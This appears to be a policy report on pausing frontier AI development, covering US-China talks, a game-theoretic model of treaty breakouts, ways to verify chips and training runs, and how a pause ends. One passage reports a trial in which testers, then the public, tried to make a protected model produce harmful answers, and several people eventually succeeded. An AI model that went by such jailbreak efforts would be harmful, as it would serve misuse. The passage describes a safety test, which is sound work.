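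*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious sign in China's public words or conduct that it is trying to build superintelligence first, although American politicians often assume that it would race whatever the United States did. The paper adds that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A secret programme would leave little public evidence, so China's intentions remain uncertain. Lifland would negotiate with China to find out what they are. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

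The two governments have begun with much smaller steps. In September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

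On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported the summit's main result on AI, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, so the public knows of the pledge mainly through one side's account.

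Nothing the US and Chinese governments had announced by late November restricts training. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests that the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than they did in September, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the incident channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones are serious enough to pass on.

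## Whether a breach could be detected and answered in time

A member of a pause treaty could train in secret even if the treaty kept chips from every outsider. Companies that had only exchanged pledges would face the same problem, since a developer can hide its newest model's capabilities until release. In either case, the others have to discover the breach and respond before it becomes decisive. The time they have to do so is called the response window.

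### A pause that pays, and a breakout that pays more

Gan adds a game about cheating to his model of a leading country and a follower. The two consider a 36-month pause on capability research, during which safety research continues. Each can then comply or secretly advance.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 to the country that advances, 0.6 to the one that waits |
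| Both race | 1.0 each |

In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, and the two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Gan subtracts 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

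Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, the compliant country may discover a breach in time to restart its own programme, in which case both also get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the compliant country would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

The amount of monitoring has a lower and an upper limit:

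1. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a country that is cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).
2. A cheat gets 1.0 if a finding comes in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. Complying is at least as good if 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5. This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or m ≥ 0.383/w.
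3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A country will accept that cost only if 2.5 − 27m is at least the 1.0 it would get from a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader, so w is 12 and deterring a breach requires 0.032 findings a month. The countries can achieve 0.056, so they can sustain a pause. They might still race, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

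### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries' computing power still doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it closes the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
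| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two limits on monitoring meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than either country gains by not racing.

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could be sustained until month 31.8. A new breakout after that could not overtake the leader before it restarted on schedule at the end of the 36 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could afford only 0.028 findings a month, and the pause would fail from the first day. The pause would last longer, until month 25.5, if the countries also agreed to match each other's safety research and could verify it, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more.

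More evenly matched rivals have less time to detect and answer a breach. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at Gan's baseline cost.

The hardwired pause would limit chip production, which has the advantage of leaving more time to detect and answer a breach. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that includes a five-year pause, would instead let computing power grow while restricting better algorithms. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", ready for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed. The defense, given in a reply in the discussion of the group's *additional research for plan a*, is that algorithms spread to secret projects but computing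 power doesn't. More chips under inspection would therefore keep the open projects ahead of the secret ones. That helps only while the open projects can use their chips to advance, which they couldn't do in a complete pause.

### One chance in three

A rate of 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter a breakout at the start, but it gives only a 32 per cent chance of detecting one within 12 months, and the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months. At that detection rate, a government would gain nothing on average by cheating, because a 68 per cent chance of an outcome worth 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of one worth 1.0 average out at 2.5, the same as complying. But a government that cheated anyway, because it miscalculated or valued winning more than Gan assumes, would succeed about two times in three.

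A cautious government would want a lower chance of a successful breakout. Cutting it to 10 per cent would require monitoring that produces 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Even the most monitoring that both countries would accept at the start gives only a 49 per cent chance of detection within the year.

Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration and says the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. If a successful breakout were worth slightly more, 4.0 instead of 3.2, with everything else the same, deterrence would require 0.058 findings a month at the start, and the countries could not sustain the agreement at all. The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

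A more dangerous race also gives countries more to gain from a pause, but it can make the leader's threat to restart less credible. In Gan's full takeoff scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheat win than restart, so its threat wouldn't deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to become credible, but the agreement could be supported only until month 10.4. In his milder scenario, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they would pay for enough monitoring for only a few days.

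Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive. In his main scenario, however, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader and still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the end of the takeoff first. A breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

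The game assumes a rate of findings but doesn't specify how inspectors would produce them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims that governments might want to check, from the properties of a training run to the results of safety tests. A pause depends mostly on the claims that are easier to check. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes before they happen. But chips, buildings and electricity are physical, so inspectors could verify a ban on large training runs more easily than a ban on dangerous models.

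Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start using simple methods, such as visiting data centres to count the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The time newer chips take to respond to servers around the world might also reveal their location, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses.

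Inspectors must also know what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The records would have to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month. If its records accounted for 99 per cent of them, the remainder would still add up to a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the Scher draft treaty, in about four months.

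Inspectors could test the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trust, which governments would have to build. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a finished model and send out text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

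*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to reveal a violation even if the others fail. If three independent layers each had a one-in-three chance of catching a breach in time, together they would have about a 70 per cent chance. But the layers may fail together. For example, a state that hides a project from its own officials weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

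Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced determined attackers. They expect states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Governments could set up the human layers sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, they can require its owner to switch it off, then check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider known chips a solvable problem, at least technically. Their analysis leaves out the commercial cost, which would be high for a company that earns its revenue by running models on those chips.

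### How small a secret project can be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the level of computing power at which a method stops working. They expect searches for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

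The next table combines their descriptions with a calculation of how long a training run would take at each site. It gives each site's size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Power | What an observer would see | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size | 4 months | 28 hours |
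| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 32 years | 4 months |

If better algorithms halved the computing needed to train a model every year, then in less than seven years a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴. The hardware for the four-month project would then fit in a container. A treaty could lower its limit to keep up, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

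The 10 MW mark comes mainly from one test, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but no one was trying to hide the sites in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could stay secret.

Splitting the chips between sites would make them harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together, so they propose tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding the data centres. This tracking works better for new chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier chips to their owners, but knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are.

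By available estimates, a state could hide only a small share of the world's AI computing power, but that share amounts to a large number of chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. A commenter on the group's research post puts the median estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the agreement starts. That is far more than the 100,000 or so chips that probably trained GPT-6 Astra, even if each of those matched several H100s. The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and the figure doesn't account for chips that inspectors might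 find later.

Gan assumes that a cheating country runs its whole programme at full speed. A small secret project is harder to find but also slower, so the other side would have more time to detect it. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project using 1 per cent of a country's chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed.

### Watching researchers

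Secret projects also need ideas for better algorithms. About half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, according to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. But ideas that work at that scale often fail in larger models, and testing them properly takes more chips.

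People are easier to watch, as Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier. Of the 28 measures he lists, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants on a state project would risk more than their jobs, so Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

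At known AI companies, software could review code for forbidden research, and inspectors could check training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team that found a better algorithm would then have trouble using it in the large data centres under inspection.

These methods will weaken as AI takes over research. A project run mostly by AI systems employs few people who could talk to an inspector or report a breach in exchange for asylum. Scher thinks that once models can do most of the work, hidden computing power will be enough to continue the research. A pause would therefore be easier to verify if governments started it before that point.

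### Inspectors who learn too much

Inspections can reveal secrets that have nothing to do with a breach. Khrushchev refused frequent visits during the nuclear test talks partly for this reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence that needed no inspectors on the ground. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

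The objection is stronger for AI, because a secret can be a small file or a single idea. An inspector who copied a model's weights would give another country the benefit of the whole training run. Leaked methods would also help a follower catch up, which would shorten the response time that inspections are meant to protect. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the risk of leaks. Rodriguez and Cox put the financial cost of Plan A's monitoring at single-digit billions of dollars at first, then 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, governments are more likely to object to the risk of exposing secrets than to the financial cost.

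Some checks expose far fewer secrets than others. Counting chips shows a country's computing capacity but not its methods, and restricting the connections between chips doesn't require access to code. Software could read a company's code and report only violations, though inspectors would have to be sure that the company hadn't tampered with the software. Switching chips off reveals almost nothing, so a complete halt may be easier to verify without exposing secrets than a limit that allows some training.

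*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments' willingness to accept intrusive checks will depend on how much they distrust each other and how worried they are about AI. Distrust increases the need for inspections but makes governments less willing to accept them. Scher also warns that governments could use the monitoring of researchers for domestic surveillance or political repression.

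### What a legal duty adds

A company that has pledged to pause can let inspectors in, but it can also legally refuse them. Under a treaty, a refusal can itself be a breach, even if nobody finds a hidden chip. The treaty can also forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites, as the nuclear arms treaties did. National laws can then punish false declarations, authorise searches and protect whistleblowers. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

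The Chemical Weapons Convention is the usual model. Its members declare their relevant activities, admit inspectors and can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same system for AI, with audits of large data centres and records linking cloud computing to identified customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also includes challenge inspections, and would give American and Chinese intelligence agencies everything the inspectors collect. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the right to do so is of little use to a government that doesn't know which site to name.

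Finding a breach does not guarantee an effective response. In 1993, after receiving intelligence from member states, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of suspected nuclear sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other members had a clear legal right to object and 13 years' warning, more than ten times the longest window in Gan's main example.

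Under an AI treaty, the compliant country would need chips, staff and a training programme that it could restart quickly, but legal procedure might delay the restart. In Gan's model, a one-month delay between a finding and the restart moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Waiting for a tribunal could easily take that long. Negotiators could instead allow members to resume training as soon as inspectors report certain kinds of evidence. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors make mistakes. Under such a rule, one false alarm could end a pause that both countries were observing.

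## How a pause ends, and the cost of one that lasts too long

A false alarm can end a pause too early, but a pause can also outlast the danger that justified it. The second risk is the main argument for keeping restraint voluntary. A company that finds its models safer than it feared can drop a pledge the same day, whereas lifting a pause set by statute usually requires a new vote, and lifting one set by treaty may require other governments' consent.

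In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and that a well-enforced international ban might become permanent because development couldn't continue anywhere. Each time the restart date arrived, officials could decide to wait a little longer.

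The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how a temporary halt can persist. The International Whaling Commission planned to review it by 1990, but lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, and it is still in force. Its supporters would say that whales still need the protection.

The same flexibility lets a developer leave when pausing becomes expensive. If a pause lasts only until a competitor catches up, it may end before the safety work is finished. More capable models are likely to be more dangerous and more profitable, so developers may be most tempted to leave when a pause is most needed. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it cited what competitors would do, not evidence that its models had become safer.

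A binding rule can be somewhat flexible too. IFP, a US think tank, proposes restraint that begins only when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Developers would then have incentives to move resources into serving customers or making such research safer.

### What waiting costs

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings response to the 2023 open letter, warns that a government halt would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. It says that delays in using language models to improve education and access to legal services would be particularly harmful.

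A pause on new training runs would leave existing models available for this work. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", Representative Casar said of his bill with Senator Sanders, according to Scripps News. But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would also stop anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause. Covered systems are generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A hospital that wanted such a model adapted to read its scans might have to wait.

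Bostrom considers a much larger benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

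That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous yearly rate at which the risk falls. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

At that point, the yearly fall in risk no longer outweighs the deaths that a successful launch would prevent. If the risk halves every year, r is 0.69 and P is 3.4 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for several starting risks.

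| Risk if launched now | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A one-year delay is too long in three of these cases and too short in the other three. Nobody knows which case applies, so the model can't show how long a pause should be.

Bostrom's analysis also counts only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a longer delay to avoid extinction. Bostrom sets that question aside and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises reaching the capability quickly, then waiting briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating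 AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people can enjoy the growth AI brings only if they avoid its risks.

Longer pauses also bring diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from the same 75 per cent risk of catastrophe as his racing model and assumes that a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff lowers it to 40 per cent. If safety research continued at the same rate, his formula would give a risk of about 18 per cent after two years and 8 or 9 per cent after three. The first year removes 35 percentage points of risk and the third about 10, though each delays the benefits by a year. The inputs are illustrative, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

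He also estimates what customers would lose if a developer spent up to a year on safety research alone before resuming its usual path. The smallest loss among versions that met his limits on risk and delay was 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. A stricter version would raise the loss to 13 per cent. These averages understate the loss to a patient who needed a treatment during the delay and died before receiving it.

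### Deciding when the danger has passed

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how nine arms-control and environmental agreements end. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term but didn't list achievements that would make it unnecessary. Most of the exit rules concern a state that wants to leave before the treaty has served its purpose.

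For AI, Finke imagines NATO members and China agreeing to cap the computing power used in training, then raising the cap in steps. The table shows how he grades the possible conditions for raising it.

| Condition | Reflects the actual danger | Easy to verify | Respects national sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
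| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A pause could end on a fixed date, which everyone can verify, but the date would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Progress on safety is a better reason to resume, but governments need some way to judge it. They could appoint a council of experts and resume when it agreed that the risk was low enough. But the experts might worry most about AI escaping control while a government worried more about unemployment, and few governments would want to hand over the decision.

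The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether a model passes a specified test. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A pause that depended on the first trial would therefore have ended too soon.

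A low number of accidents would be weak evidence too, because limited models may behave well even if more powerful ones would not. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident deliberately.

Several arms treaties let a country withdraw when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and in practice the country judges this for itself. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Many states still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

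A government can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave if all the others consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental, unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

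### Five years, and four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members can't agree on them within five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke would impose limits on frontier AI training at once and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would set the limits first because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion.

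His plan could reward deadlock, because a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests a variation in which only a chosen group of members would have to agree to move to the next phase. This would remove some vetoes but make joining less attractive to governments outside the group.

He would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Suppose a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier site is 12 months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time a four-month build was finished. If the treaty required a year's notice,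 the member might have to wait eight months while the outsider trained.

The four months depend on members noticing the construction immediately. If they noticed two months late, the outsider could start training first, though its run would still take time. If members could reliably prevent or predict such a build-up, the notice period could be longer. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

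A short notice period also gives the remaining members less time to respond to a departure. The departing government could use the months of notice to prepare data and assemble chips.

### What developers build during a one-year pause

Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations throughout 2028. The ban lapses on 31 December unless Congress renews it. Developers can still sell existing models, build data centres and run experiments below the limit.

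Developers' plans for the end of a ban depend on whether they expect it to be renewed. Suppose a developer can spend $4 billion on preparations that will be worth $10 billion if it can start a large run on 1 January and nothing if it can't. Preparing pays if the chance that the ban lapses is above 40 per cent. If the developer could recover $3 billion after a renewal by using the equipment to serve customers, preparing would pay at any chance above about 14 per cent, so even a company that thought renewal likely might get ready to train.

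A developer that has spent money preparing for a ban to end has more reason to lobby against renewing it. Finke warns that a known end date gives interested parties an obvious time to press governments. Widespread preparation could therefore make the ban more likely to lapse, which would encourage more preparation.

A stricter law could require developers to use all their computing power to serve customers. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might still generate training data in advance and store it, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. It proposes this rule only as a stopgap until the government has better controls and can let training resume.

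Preparation can also undo much of the delay. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing during the pause. By his equations, a developer that stopped for the first year of an 18-month takeoff and then put its usual half of computing power into research would finish in about 11 more months, only five months late. It would also pass through the dangerous stages faster than it would have without the pause. Safety research done during the year would still help, but developers would have less time to respond to what the new models did.

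Congress could reduce this rush by raising the limit in steps, perhaps doubling it every three months in 2029. A developer that had stockpiled chips then couldn't use them all in one run on the first day. Congress could also tie each increase to safety tests, which would give developers a reason to spend the pause preparing for them. A fixed expiry date gives them no such reason, because training resumes even if they have learned nothing about safety.

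### Who has to make the case for renewal

As a moratorium nears its end, Brookings expects some people to seek an extension, some to want it lifted and some to propose different rules. This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to plan hiring, research and products. Whether the law lets the moratorium expire or continue if nobody acts determines who has to win the argument.

| Rule at the end of 2028 | Who needs a decision | Result of deadlock |
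|---|---|---|
| The ban lapses unless Congress renews it | Supporters of the pause | Training resumes |
| The ban continues until Congress repeals it | Opponents of the pause | The pause continues |
| The ban ends when a regulator certifies that safety conditions are met | Developers and anyone else who wants to resume | The pause continues |

If the law lapsed unless renewed, supporters of the pause would have to get a renewal past the Senate's 60-vote rule and a possible veto, and 41 senators could let training resume by blocking it. If the ban instead lasted until repealed, 41 senators could keep it in force by blocking repeal. The same evidence could therefore lead to training resuming under the first law and staying banned under the second.

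If 2028 passed without a disaster, it might be hard to tell whether the pause had prevented one. Supporters could say it had, and opponents could say the danger had never existed. Bostrom warns that people who come to see an early pause as pointless may refuse a later one that would do more good.

Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction, will want developers to prove that resuming is safe, because Congress can later lift a mistaken pause. But extending a pause by mistake may also lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments, and officials can more easily avoid deciding whether to end a pause if it has no end date. If the pause expires unless renewed, they have to decide, but the burden of proof falls on those who think the danger remains.

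Congress could share that burden by requiring developers to submit safety evidence in September and independent assessors to report on it in November. It could then guarantee a December vote on renewing the pause, decided by simple majority, as it already does in the Senate for some resolutions to overturn new regulations. A minority of senators could no longer end the pause by blocking a vote, but the president could still veto its renewal.
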